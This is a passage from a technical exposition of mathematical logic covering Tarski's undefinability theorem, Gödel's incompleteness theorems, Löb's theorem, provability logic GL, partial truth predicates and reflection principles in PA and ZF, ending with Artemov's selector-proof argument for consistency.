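The arithmetical hierarchy also ranks the sets of numbers definable in arithmetic. The sets whose membership an algorithm can decide are at the bottom, and the set of codes of PA's theorems, which has a Σ1 definition, is one step above them.

The set of codes of true sentences is above all of these. A number n satisfies the formula φ(x) exactly when the sentence φ(n) is true, so someone who could look up whether any sentence is true could also find out whether any number belongs to any definable set. In particular, they could find out whether any given computer program ever stops.

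We can also prove Tarski's theorem with Georg Cantor's diagonal argument instead of the diagonal lemma. We list all formulas with one free variable as φ₀(x), φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and make a table whose entry in row m and column n shows whether φₘ is true of n. Every definable set has a row in this table. If truth were definable, we could define the set of numbers n for which φₙ is false of n. But this set differs from row 0 at column 0, from row 1 at column 1, and so on, so it would be a definable set without a row, which is impossible.

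In second-order arithmetic, a single quantifier over sets is enough to define arithmetical truth, and it can be either "there is" or "for all". Exactly one set of arithmetical sentences obeys Tarski's clauses, so an arithmetical sentence φ is true if and only if some such set contains it, or equivalently, if and only if every such set does.

### Incompleteness from undefinability

Tarski's theorem gives a short proof of the first incompleteness theorem for sound theories. Let T be a sound theory that contains Q and has a computable set of axioms. A Σ1 formula defines the set of sentences that T proves, but no formula defines the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. Everything T proves is true, so there is some true sentence that T doesn't prove. T doesn't prove the negation of this sentence either, because the negation is false.

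Unlike Gödel's argument, this proof doesn't produce an example of an undecided sentence. It also assumes that T is sound, whereas Rosser's argument needs only consistency.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a variant that needs only consistency, though it doesn't produce an example either. Suppose T is consistent and contains Q, and an algorithm can decide which sentences T proves. Q represents every relation that an algorithm can decide, so there is a formula W such that T proves W(⌜φ⌝) if T proves φ, and refutes W(⌜φ⌝) otherwise. Let L be the liar sentence for W.

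- If T proves L, it proves both W(⌜L⌝) and ¬W(⌜L⌝).
- If T doesn't prove L, it proves ¬W(⌜L⌝), and therefore L.

Both cases are impossible, so T has no such algorithm. A complete theory always has one, namely a search through all its proofs, so T is incomplete.

It also follows that no algorithm can decide which first-order sentences are true in every structure, a theorem Alonzo Church proved in 1936. Q has finitely many axioms, so we can join them into one sentence A. Q proves φ exactly when A → φ is true in every structure. An algorithm that decides truth in every structure would therefore also decide which sentences Q proves.

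The proof from soundness has an advantage over Gödel's first theorem, because it only needs a formula of arithmetic that defines the axioms, not an algorithm that recognises them. For example, take PA together with every true Π1 sentence. No algorithm can recognise these axioms. If one could, Gödel's theorem would give a true Π1 sentence that the axioms don't prove, but every true Π1 sentence is already an axiom. Arithmetic can still define them, because a Π1 sentence is true exactly when a search for a counterexample never ends.

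If we add every true Π1 sentence to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory settles Goldbach's conjecture and the Gödel sentence of PA. By Tarski's theorem, it still leaves some sentences undecided, and Goodstein's theorem is one of them. Suppose PA could prove Goodstein's theorem with the help of a true Π1 sentence π. (Several such sentences can be combined into one.) Then PA alone would prove that for every starting number there is a y such that either the sequence reaches 0 within y steps or y is a counterexample to π. Since π has no counterexamples, the smallest such y is always the number of steps the sequence takes. So PA would prove that a search for y always succeeds, even though the result grows as fast as the length of Goodstein's sequences, which Kirby and Paris's result rules out.

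Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, combines Gödel's and Tarski's results in a single theorem. Any sound extension of PA with a Σn definition fails to prove some true Πn sentence. The case n = 1 is Gödel's theorem for sound theories, and the cases for all n together imply Tarski's theorem. For each n, the proof constructs such an unprovable sentence by applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable from these axioms", as Gödel did.

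Tarski also considered a rule of proof with infinitely many premises, which leads from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on to ∀xA(x). With this rule, Q proves every true sentence of arithmetic, because the rule matches the clause for "for all" in Tarski's definition of truth. But proofs can then be infinitely long, and nobody could write down or check such a proof. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of sentences provable with this rule.

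### Gödel's and Tarski's discoveries

Gödel discovered the undefinability of truth in 1930, before he reached the published form of his incompleteness theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was trying to contribute to Hilbert's program by proving the consistency of second-order arithmetic using ordinary arithmetic. His attempt required a definition of truth, and he ran into the liar paradox. He concluded that arithmetic can't define arithmetical truth, and inferred that some true sentences have no proof.

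Many philosophers in Gödel's circle in Vienna distrusted the concept of truth. Gödel therefore worked hard to remove it from his argument, and introduced ω-consistency to state his assumptions in terms of proofs alone. His letters to Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays show that he knew the undefinability result at the time.

Tarski presented his work on truth to the Warsaw Scientific Society in March 1931. In a footnote to the 1933 text, quoted by the logician Murawski, he wrote that the original version contained only conjectures about the undefinability of truth, based partly on his own research and partly on a short announcement Gödel had published a few months earlier. Tarski proved the theorem in the 1933 text, using Gödel's diagonal method.

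## Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency

Gödel's 1931 paper ends with the second incompleteness theorem. Let T be a theory that contains PA, and let ⊥ be the false sentence 0 = 1. T is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", expresses the consistency of T. Logicians abbreviate it as Con(T). The theorem is that **if T is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(T)**.

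The proof reuses the first half of the first theorem, which shows that a consistent T doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G. That argument is short and only concerns finite proofs, so it can be carried out in T. T therefore proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). But ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is equivalent to G, so if T also proved Con(T), it would prove G and be inconsistent.

The hard part is showing that T can carry out the argument. Gödel promised the details in a later paper but never published it. According to *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019), Hilbert and Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, based on a list of conditions that the provability formula must meet. Martin Löb later replaced their list with a simpler one.

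### The derivability conditions

From here on, □φ is short for Prov(⌜φ⌝), so Con(T) is ¬□⊥. The conditions are, for all sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. In words: when φ is provable, T can prove that it is.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). In words: T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ.
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. In words: T proves that if φ is provable, then "φ is provable" is provable too.

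D1 doesn't imply that T proves φ → □φ for every φ. For example, T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so if T also proved G → □G, it would refute G, but no 1-consistent theory refutes its Gödel sentence.

The usual provability formula for PA meets all of these conditions. D1 holds because PA can check any given proof by calculation. D2 holds because adding ψ as a last line after a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and PA can prove this in general. D3 requires carrying out the proof of Σ1-completeness inside PA. PA can then prove φ → □φ for every Σ1 sentence φ, and D3 follows because □φ is a Σ1 sentence. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, puts the full proof of D3 at about a dozen pages.

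Q is too weak for this argument. Bezboruah and Shepherdson proved a version of the second theorem for Q in 1976, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a debate about whether any sentence expresses consistency in so weak a theory.

### The proof inside the theory

T proves each of the following lines:

1. G → (□G → ⊥), by the diagonal lemma, since □G → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□G
2. □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from 1 by D1
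3. □G → □(□G → ⊥), from 2 by D2
4. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from 3 by D2
5. □G → □□G, by D3
6. □G → □⊥, from 4 and 5
7. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, from 6
8. Con(T) → G, from 7 by the diagonal lemma

By line 8, any theory that contains T and proves Con(T) also proves G. If T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so it doesn't prove Con(T) either.

T also proves the converse, G → Con(T). A contradiction implies every sentence, so T proves □⊥ → □G, and hence ¬□G → ¬□⊥. **The Gödel sentence is therefore provably equivalent to Con(T).** If T is 1-consistent, it doesn't refute G, so it doesn't refute Con(T) either. For PA, the equivalence means that PA + ¬Con(PA) is the same theory as PA + ¬G, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

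A proof of Con(T) in T would not be very reassuring, because an inconsistent T would also prove it. Hilbert's plan called for a proof in a weaker theory, but PA can't prove Con(ZFC), because ZFC would then prove its own consistency. Willard (2020) points out in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* that Gödel was at first cautious about what his result meant for Hilbert's plan. In 1931 he left open the possibility of finite methods of proof that his formal system couldn't express.

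### Löb's theorem

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. H resembles the Gödel sentence without the negation, but its truth is much harder to determine. If T proves H, then □H is true and so is H; otherwise both are false.

Löb showed in 1955 that T proves H, as a case of a more general theorem: **if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.** His proof adapts a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by what it states, Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

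Löb replaced "true" with "provable". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → φ). Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves:

1. S → (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from 1 by D1
3. □S → □(□S → φ), from 2 by D2
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), from 3 by D2
5. □S → □□S, by D3
6. □S → □φ, from 4 and 5
7. □S → φ, from 6 and the assumption □φ → φ
8. S, from 7 by the diagonal lemma
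9. □S, from 8 by D1
10. φ, from 7 and 9

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it proves ⊥.

Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem, which makes it less mysterious. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, the statement that T doesn't prove φ. T can prove that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

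Tarski's theorem also follows from Löb's argument. If T proved every T-biconditional for some formula W, then W would satisfy D1, D2 and D3, and T would prove W(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ, so T would prove every sentence.

### What a theory can prove about its own soundness

If T is sound, then □φ → φ is true for every sentence φ. Logicians call this schema soundness reflection. By Löb's theorem, **a consistent T proves □φ → φ only for those sentences φ that it proves anyway**, even though each instance means only that φ holds if T proves it. For the sentences T proves, the instance is trivial, because a conditional follows from its second half.

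For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" only if it proves the conjecture itself. If PA doesn't prove the conjecture, then by the completeness theorem there is a model of PA in which the conjecture is false but "PA proves Goldbach's conjecture" is true. The "proof" in this model has a nonstandard code, and PA can't rule out such codes.

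The same limit applies to claims that something is unprovable. T proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ, so if it proved ¬□φ for even one φ, it would prove Con(T). For example, PA can prove that 0 = 1 is false, but not that 0 = 1 is unprovable in PA.

PA can prove "if φ follows from F, then φ" for any finite set F of its axioms and every sentence φ. The proofs use partial truth predicates. Sergei Artemov relies on a similar fact when he argues that PA can establish its own consistency in a different sense. Every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so these results together cover every actual proof. But each F needs its own argument, and PA can't combine these arguments into a single proof about all of its proofs.

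Adding all instances of □φ → φ to T gives a stronger theory that proves Con(T), but Löb's theorem applies to the new theory's own provability formula. A stronger form of reflection, called uniform reflection, allows φ to contain a free variable. An agent that acts only on proofs in T faces the same limit when it considers whether to trust a successor that also acts only on proofs in T.

### A proof without a self-referring sentence

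The proofs above depend on the self-referring sentences G and S. In *From Tarski to Gödel*, Visser (2019) derives the second theorem from Tarski's theorem without constructing any such sentence. He finds it unsatisfying to have essentially one kind of proof for such an important theorem, and hopes a different proof will lead to new generalisations.

His argument uses Henkin's method for building a model of a consistent theory. Roughly, the method goes through all sentences in order and makes each one true if it is consistent with the theory and the earlier choices. PA + Con(PA) is strong enough to formalize this construction. In any model of PA + Con(PA), the construction therefore defines a second model of PA, together with a formula H(x) that is true of exactly the sentences true in that second model.

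Suppose that PA proves Con(PA).

1. Go through the Σ1 sentences one by one, and add each to PA if the result is still consistent. Let M be a model of the theory we end up with.
2. Con(PA) is true in M, so Henkin's construction in M gives a model M′ of PA.
3. M′ starts with a copy of M and may continue with larger numbers. If a Σ1 sentence is true in M, some number makes it true, and the same number makes it true in M′. No other Σ1 sentence is true in M′, because we already added every one that we consistently could. So M and M′ agree on all Σ1 sentences.
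4. Con(PA) is also true in M′, so the construction in M′ gives a third model M″. Each choice in the construction depends only on whether certain Σ1 sentences are true. M and M′ agree about these, so both constructions make the same choices, and M′ and M″ agree on every sentence of arithmetic.
5. A sentence φ is therefore true in M′ exactly when it is true in M″, and hence exactly when H(⌜φ⌝) is true in M′. So H defines truth in M′. By Tarski's theorem, this is impossible in a model of PA.

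This doesn't remove self-reference, because the usual proof of Tarski's theorem uses the liar sentence. Visser doesn't think anyone has yet found a convincing proof of either theorem that avoids self-reference entirely. But his derivation shows that the second theorem needs no self-reference beyond what Tarski's theorem requires. It also avoids D3. Thomas Jech's proof for set theory works with models in a similar way.

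Visser's argument also shows that the false sentence ¬Con(PA) is among the Σ1 sentences we add in step 1, whatever order we consider them in. It is an open question how much of the argument can be formalized in a weak theory, since it relies heavily on models.

### Formulas that only look like consistency

The first incompleteness theorem works for any formula that represents the proof relation, but the second depends on which formula is used. Two formulas can be true of exactly the same numbers without T being able to prove that they are, and T may then prove the "consistency" statement built from one but not the other.

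A crude example is the formula "x is provable, and x is not ⌜0 = 1⌝". If T is consistent, this formula is true of exactly the provable sentences. T easily proves that the formula isn't true of 0 = 1, but this has nothing to do with whether T is consistent. The formula doesn't meet D2, because T can't prove that applying modus ponens to sentences that satisfy it never yields 0 = 1. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) credits Andrzej Mostowski with an example of a Σ1 provability formula to which the second theorem doesn't apply.

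Rosser's proof of the first theorem suggests a less artificial formula: "some number codes a proof of x, and no smaller number codes a proof of the negation of x". For a consistent T, this is again true of exactly the provable sentences. PA proves that it isn't true of 0 = 1. Let n code a proof in PA of 0 ≠ 1. A proof of 0 = 1 only counts if its code is at most n, and PA can check all the numbers up to n and find no such proof. So PA has shown only that any proof of 0 = 1 comes after a proof of 0 ≠ 1. **That could also be true of an inconsistent theory.**

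Rosser's formula depends on how we code proofs, so there are many versions of it. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), some satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3. None satisfies both, because D1 always holds and the second theorem would apply to any version that satisfied all three.

Even the word "consistent" has several translations into arithmetic. Kurahashi compares three of them:

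| Consistency sentence | Conditions that make it unprovable |
|---|---|
| No formula is provable together with its negation | Hilbert and Bernays's conditions |
| 0 ≠ 0 is not provable | D1, D2 and D3 |
| Some formula is not provable | D1, with general versions of D2 and of "every logical theorem is provable" |

For the usual provability formula, T proves that all three sentences are equivalent. For some unusual formulas that meet D1, D2 and D3, T proves the third sentence but not the second. Gödel stated his theorem using the third, so these conditions are not quite enough to prove it in that form.

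D1, D2 and D3 don't single out provability either. The formula "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three, since T proves it of every sentence. For this formula, the second theorem only shows that T can't prove that "0 = 1" isn't a sentence.

### Feferman's description of the axioms of PA

In 1960, Solomon Feferman found an example in which the definition of proof is completely standard. Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, changed only the formula that describes the axioms. Let π(x) be the usual formula for "x is an axiom of PA", and let π*(x) be:

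"x is an axiom of PA, and no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA with codes up to x."

Since PA is consistent, π* is true of exactly the axioms of PA. PA also proves π*(n) for each axiom n, because it proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. Let Con* be the sentence "no contradiction follows from the axioms that satisfy π*".

PA proves Con* as follows. Suppose that there is a proof of a contradiction from axioms that satisfy π*. It uses finitely many of them, so let x be the one with the largest code. Then a contradiction follows from the axioms up to x, so x doesn't satisfy π* after all. (If the proof uses no axioms of PA, the contradiction follows from logic alone, and PA can prove that this is impossible.)

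In effect, π* describes the longest consistent initial part of the list of PA's axioms. PA proves that this part is consistent, which is true by definition, but it can't prove that the part includes every axiom, because then it would also prove Con(PA).

In Feferman's version of the second theorem, if a Σ1 formula describes the axioms of a consistent extension of PA, that theory doesn't prove the corresponding consistency sentence. This excludes π*, which isn't Σ1 because it contains the clause that *no* number codes a proof of a contradiction.

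In a later memoir, *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman says that, whatever the formula's form, it is enough that some finite set of PA's axioms proves the formula for exactly the numbers that code axioms. PA as a whole does this for π*, but no finite part of it does. The further we go along the list of axioms, the stronger the axioms PA needs to prove that the list so far is consistent.

### Theories that do prove their own consistency

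Dan Willard has constructed weak theories that prove their own consistency, using sentences that do express it. Each theory has an axiom, built with the diagonal lemma, that is equivalent to "no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one". Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by the second theorem. Willard's theories remain consistent because of two restrictions.

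First, they can't prove that every two numbers have a product, though they can prove that every two numbers have a sum. They can still express x × y = z and prove many facts about it.

This matters because multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. With multiplication, a short series of steps can define a number whose binary form is far longer than the series itself, and long enough to encode the number's own definition. Addition alone produces numbers too short for this. Willard offers this as an intuition and gives the full proof elsewhere.

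Second, proofs in these theories use semantic tableaux. To prove a sentence, we assume its negation and split the assumption into cases, until every case contains a contradiction. This method proves the same theorems as the usual one, but it has no modus ponens, so the proofs can be much longer. If we let proofs use φ ∨ ¬φ as an axiom for every φ, each theorem takes about as many steps as it would with modus ponens, and the consistency axiom makes the theory inconsistent.

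Both restrictions are close to necessary. With ordinary proofs, no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor and the usual laws of addition and multiplication. With tableau proofs, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) notes that Willard's exceptions fail if the theory also proves that products always exist. They still hold if we add a version of the approximate multiplication that computers use for very large numbers.

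These theories can still be strong in some ways. One of them has the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each Π1 sentence φ in its language, so it proves every Π1 theorem of PA in that language. But its proof of its own consistency just restates a separate axiom. We need Willard's argument from outside the theory to know that this axiom is safe to add, and that argument assumes that PA is consistent.

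### The logic of provability

D1, D2, D3 and Löb's theorem don't depend on which sentences φ and ψ are. We can therefore study them in a simple language with letters p, q and so on for sentences, the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. The system GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has the following axioms for all formulas A and B of this language:

- every formula that is true by its connectives alone, such as A ∨ ¬A
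- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The last axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside the theory. The rules are modus ponens and the inference from A to □A. The counterpart of D3, □A → □□A, follows from these axioms, so it doesn't need to be one.

We translate a formula of GL into arithmetic by replacing each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and □ with the provability formula of PA. If GL proves a formula, PA proves all of its translations, because PA satisfies the derivability conditions and can prove Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, so **GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every translation of it**. This means GL proves every general principle about provability in PA that its language can express and PA can prove.

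An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although no algorithm can do this for PA. The algorithm checks finite trees. Each sentence letter is true or false at each point of a tree, and □A is true at a point if A is true at every point above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every point of every such tree, and that for each formula it is enough to check trees of limited size.

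In GL, the second incompleteness theorem is the formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, "if T is consistent, it doesn't prove that it is". At the top points of a tree, □⊥ is true because there are no points above them, so ¬□⊥ is false and the formula is true. At any lower point, ¬□⊥ is true, but it is false at some top point above, so □¬□⊥ is false and the formula is again true. Since the formula is true at every point, GL proves it.

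The first theorem is related to a formula that GL doesn't prove, □p ∨ □¬p. In a tree with two points above its root, where p is true at one and false at the other, □p and □¬p are both false at the root. By Solovay's theorem, there is then a sentence φ for which PA doesn't prove □φ ∨ □¬φ. PA leaves this φ undecided, because if it proved φ or ¬φ, then by D1 it would also prove □φ or □¬φ, and therefore the disjunction. Solovay's proof builds such sentences by imitating the tree in arithmetic. But Arbital's *Provability logic* cautions that GL's failure to prove a formula doesn't determine whether PA proves a particular translation of it. If p is 0 = 0, for instance, PA does prove □p ∨ □¬p.

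GL also helps determine what self-referring sentences are equivalent to. For example, let N be a sentence that T proves equivalent to the provability of N's own negation (N ↔ □¬N).

1. T proves □⊥ → □¬N, because a contradiction implies everything. Since □¬N is equivalent to N, T proves □⊥ → N.
2. In the other direction, N implies □¬N, which implies □□¬N by D3.
3. T proves □¬N → N, so by D1 and D2, □□¬N implies □N.
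4. So N implies both □¬N and □N, and therefore □⊥.

N is thus equivalent to □⊥, "T is inconsistent". If T is 1-consistent, N is false and T leaves it undecided.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every sentence p that refers to itself only inside □ is equivalent to a sentence without self-reference, which an algorithm can find. All sentences that satisfy the same equivalence are provably equivalent to each other.

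| What T proves about p | What p is equivalent to | What a 1-consistent T does with p |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p (Gödel) | ¬□⊥ | leaves it undecided |
| p ↔ □p (Henkin) | 0 = 0 | proves it |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | leaves it undecided |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | ⊥ | refutes it |
| p ↔ (□p → φ) (Löb) | □φ → φ | proves it only if it proves φ |

GL is the provability logic of many theories, including ZFC if ZFC is 1-consistent, so it doesn't show how they differ. Its language also has no quantifiers. Adding them makes the principles far more complicated. Valery Vardanyan showed in 1986 that no algorithm can even list the quantified principles for which PA proves every translation.

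## Defining truth for one level of complexity at a time

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetic sentences. But for each n, PA has a partial truth predicate, a formula that defines truth for the Σn sentences. Using these predicates, PA can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent.

### Building the predicates

A Δ0 sentence has only bounded quantifiers, so a finite calculation settles whether it is true. For example, a table with three rows evaluates the sentence ∀x < SS0 (x × x = x):

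| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 × 0 = 0 | true |
| S0 × S0 = S0 | true |
| ∀x < SS0 (x × x = x) | true |

A table is correct if every row follows from the rows above it by Tarski's clauses, or by calculation if the row is an equation or inequality. A number can code a table, so we can define True₀(y) as "y is a Δ0 sentence, and some correct table gives it the value true". This is a Σ1 formula. PA proves that every Δ0 sentence appears in a correct table and that no two correct tables disagree. We can therefore replace "some correct table" with "every correct table that contains y", which gives an equivalent Π1 formula.

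From here on, each unbounded quantifier in the sentence becomes a quantifier in the truth predicate:

- TrueΣ1(y): y has the form ∃xψ(x) with ψ in Δ0, and True₀ holds of ψ(n) for some number n.
- TrueΠ1(y): y has the form ∀xψ(x) with ψ in Δ0, and True₀ holds of ψ(n) for every number n.
- TrueΣ2(y): y has the form ∃xψ(x) with ψ in Π1, and TrueΠ1 holds of ψ(n) for some number n.

We define truth for the higher levels in the same way. If a sentence has several quantifiers of the same kind in a row, we use a list of values for them instead of a single value. TrueΣn is itself a Σn formula, because we can choose the version of True₀ that adds no new alternation of quantifiers.

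The sentence "there is a number x such that no y > x has both y and y + 2 prime" is Σ2. Applying TrueΣ2 to its code gives "there is an n such that, for every m, the calculation shows that m is not above n or that m and m + 2 are not both prime". PA proves that the two sentences are equivalent. In the same way, **PA proves TrueΣn(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every Σn sentence φ**.

Van Oosten (1999) carries out the construction in full in *Introduction to Peano Arithmetic*. His version also covers formulas with free variables, by keeping a list of the variables' values. The code of a Σn formula can then stand for the set the formula defines, which lets PA describe some of its own models. *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 10* mentions another version, which ranks sentences by how deeply their connectives and quantifiers are nested.

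### Why the predicates don't merge

We cannot define "y is true" as "for some n, y is a Σn sentence and TrueΣn(y)", because the n in TrueΣn is part of our name for the formula, not a variable in it. The formula gets longer as n increases. An algorithm can write out TrueΣn for any given n, but joining all of these formulas with "or" would produce an infinitely long one.

No definition of truth can avoid the growth in complexity. By the liar argument, no Σn formula defines truth for the Πn sentences. Exchanging Σ and Π in the argument proves that no Πn formula defines truth for the Σn sentences.

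So TrueΣn is exactly as complex as the sentences it covers. A predicate that is correct for both Σn and Πn sentences must be more complex than either kind of sentence.

### The consistency of finite parts

Let PAₙ be the theory whose axioms are the first n axioms of PA in some fixed list. Mostowski's reflexivity theorem is that **for every n, PA proves Con(PAₙ)**. The idea is that the axioms are true, that proofs preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. PA can't say this about all of its axioms, but it can say it about finitely many:

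1. Choose a level k that is high enough for the first n axioms, with some room to spare.
2. PA proves each of these axioms, and therefore proves that TrueΣk holds of each of them.
3. Suppose that there is a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms. Rewrite it so that no line is above level k.
4. By induction on the number of lines, TrueΣk holds of every line.
5. TrueΣk doesn't hold of 0 = 1, so there is no such proof.

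Step 3 is necessary because modus ponens can derive 0 = 1 from ψ and ψ → 0 = 1, where ψ has far more quantifiers than any of the axioms. TrueΣk isn't correct for such a ψ, so without step 3 the induction in step 4 would fail. Choosing a larger k doesn't help, because the argument has to cover every proof from the n axioms, and there is no limit to how complex the lines of these proofs can be.

Gerhard Gentzen found an algorithm that removes such detours. It turns any proof into one whose lines consist only of parts of the axioms and the conclusion, so the axioms limit how complex the lines can get. The new proof can be enormously longer, but PA can prove that the algorithm always succeeds.

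Step 4 uses the induction axiom for a formula that contains TrueΣk, and this axiom is usually not among the first n in PA's list. PA thus proves the consistency of its first n axioms by using later ones.

### PA has no finite axiomatisation

Suppose that some finite set of sentences had exactly the same theorems as PA. PA would prove each of these sentences from finitely many axioms, so for some n, PAₙ would have all the theorems of PA. One of these theorems is Con(PAₙ). PAₙ would then prove its own consistency, which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem. **So no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA.**

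More generally, no consistent extension of PA in the same language is finitely axiomatisable. Van Oosten proves this with models instead of the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T is such an extension with finitely many axioms, each of complexity Σk or lower.

1. Take a nonstandard model of T and a nonstandard element a in it. Keep only those elements that some Σk formula singles out with the help of a. The axioms of T are still true in this smaller structure.
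2. Each remaining element has a definition whose code is an ordinary number. So for every nonstandard d in the structure, every element has a definition with a code below d. TrueΣk lets us express this as a formula about d.
3. In a model of PA, no formula is true of exactly the nonstandard elements. If the structure were a model of PA, the formula would therefore also be true of some ordinary number d.
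4. The structure would then have at most d elements. But it contains all the ordinary numbers, so it isn't a model of PA.

This is a contradiction, because T extends PA and every model of T is therefore a model of PA.

### Every finite part, but not all of them at once

The proofs of Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) and so on all follow the same recipe, and PA can verify that the recipe works. It therefore proves one general statement about these proofs, but not the general statement about consistency:

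| Sentence | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| Con(PAₙ), for any particular n | yes |
| For every n, PA proves Con(PAₙ) | yes |
| For every n, Con(PAₙ) | no, if PA is consistent |

A proof of a contradiction in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so "for every n, Con(PAₙ)" is equivalent to Con(PA). Deriving it in PA from the sentence in the second row would require the principle "for every n, if PA proves Con(PAₙ), then Con(PAₙ)", which is a case of soundness reflection with a variable. PA proves this principle for each particular n, because it proves Con(PAₙ), but it doesn't prove the general principle.

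A model of PA + ¬Con(PA) shows the difference. In this model, Con(PAₙ) is true for every ordinary n but false from some nonstandard n onwards. Feferman's unusual description of the axioms cuts off the list at this point. The sentence "for every n, PA proves Con(PAₙ)" is still true in the model, because in the model PA is inconsistent and so proves everything.

### Reflection in set theory

Set theory arranges all sets in a hierarchy of levels Vα, one for each ordinal α. V₀ is empty, and the level after Vα consists of all subsets of Vα. At a limit ordinal such as ω, which has infinitely many ordinals below it but no last one, the level is the union of all the levels below.

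The reflection theorem states that, for any finite list of formulas, ZF proves that there is a level Vα in which each formula is true of exactly those elements of Vα of which it is true in the whole universe. In particular, **for any finite list of its own axioms, ZF proves that they are all true in some Vα**. For example, Vω satisfies every axiom of ZF except infinity. Vω+ω also satisfies infinity, but not every instance of replacement, the axiom schema by which the values of a definable function on a set form a set. A list with more of these instances may need a much higher level.

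To find a suitable Vα, we rewrite each "for all" in the list as "there is no counterexample" and start at any level. Whenever a formula in the list contains "there is an x such that ψ(x, p)", the next level must contain such an x for every p in the current level that has one anywhere in the universe. Replacement guarantees that such a level exists. We repeat this step infinitely many times and take the union of the levels. If the universe contains an example for some p in the union, the union contains one too, so the union and the universe agree about the formulas in the list.

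This construction has to mention each ψ separately, because ZF can't define truth in the universe for all formulas at once. But Vα is a set, so ZF can define truth in Vα for sentences of every complexity. ZF can therefore prove the consistency of any given finite list of its axioms without first rewriting any proofs. As with PA, it follows that ZF, if consistent, has no finite axiomatisation.

ZF also proves the compactness theorem, but combining this with the reflection theorem does not give a proof in ZF that ZF has a model, and hence that ZF is consistent. To apply compactness, ZF would have to prove the single sentence "every finite set of axioms of ZF has a model". The reflection theorem only provides a separate theorem of ZF for each finite list of axioms that we can write down. In a model of ZF with nonstandard numbers, "every finite set" also includes sets with a nonstandard number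 of axioms, which none of these theorems covers.

We can add a constant κ to the language of ZF and, for each axiom φ of ZF, a new axiom "φ is true in Vκ". Any proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and ZF already proves that some level Vα satisfies those. The extended theory therefore proves no new theorems in the language of ZF, so it doesn't prove Con(ZF) if ZF is consistent. For each axiom of ZF, it proves that the axiom is true in Vκ, but it doesn't prove the single statement that all of them are.

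### Artemov's consistency proof

Artemov argues that a uniform family of proofs like this is enough for PA to prove its own consistency, an argument he first made in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", so that Con(PA) is ∀xC(x). In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov says that Hilbert treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and wanted a method that handles any given proof and a proof that the method always works.

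Artemov calls this a selector proof. For a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, it consists of a computable function s, called the selector, and a proof in PA that s(x) codes a proof of F(x) for every x. His selector for consistency takes any proof D in PA and does the following:

1. It joins all the lines of D into one sentence and finds an n for which this sentence is Σn.
2. It uses D itself to prove the sentence, and then proves that TrueΣn holds of it.
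3. It proves that TrueΣn doesn't hold of 0 = 1, and concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

The selector chooses n after it receives D, so it doesn't need to rewrite D. Mostowski's theorem requires the rewriting because a single n has to work for infinitely many proofs.

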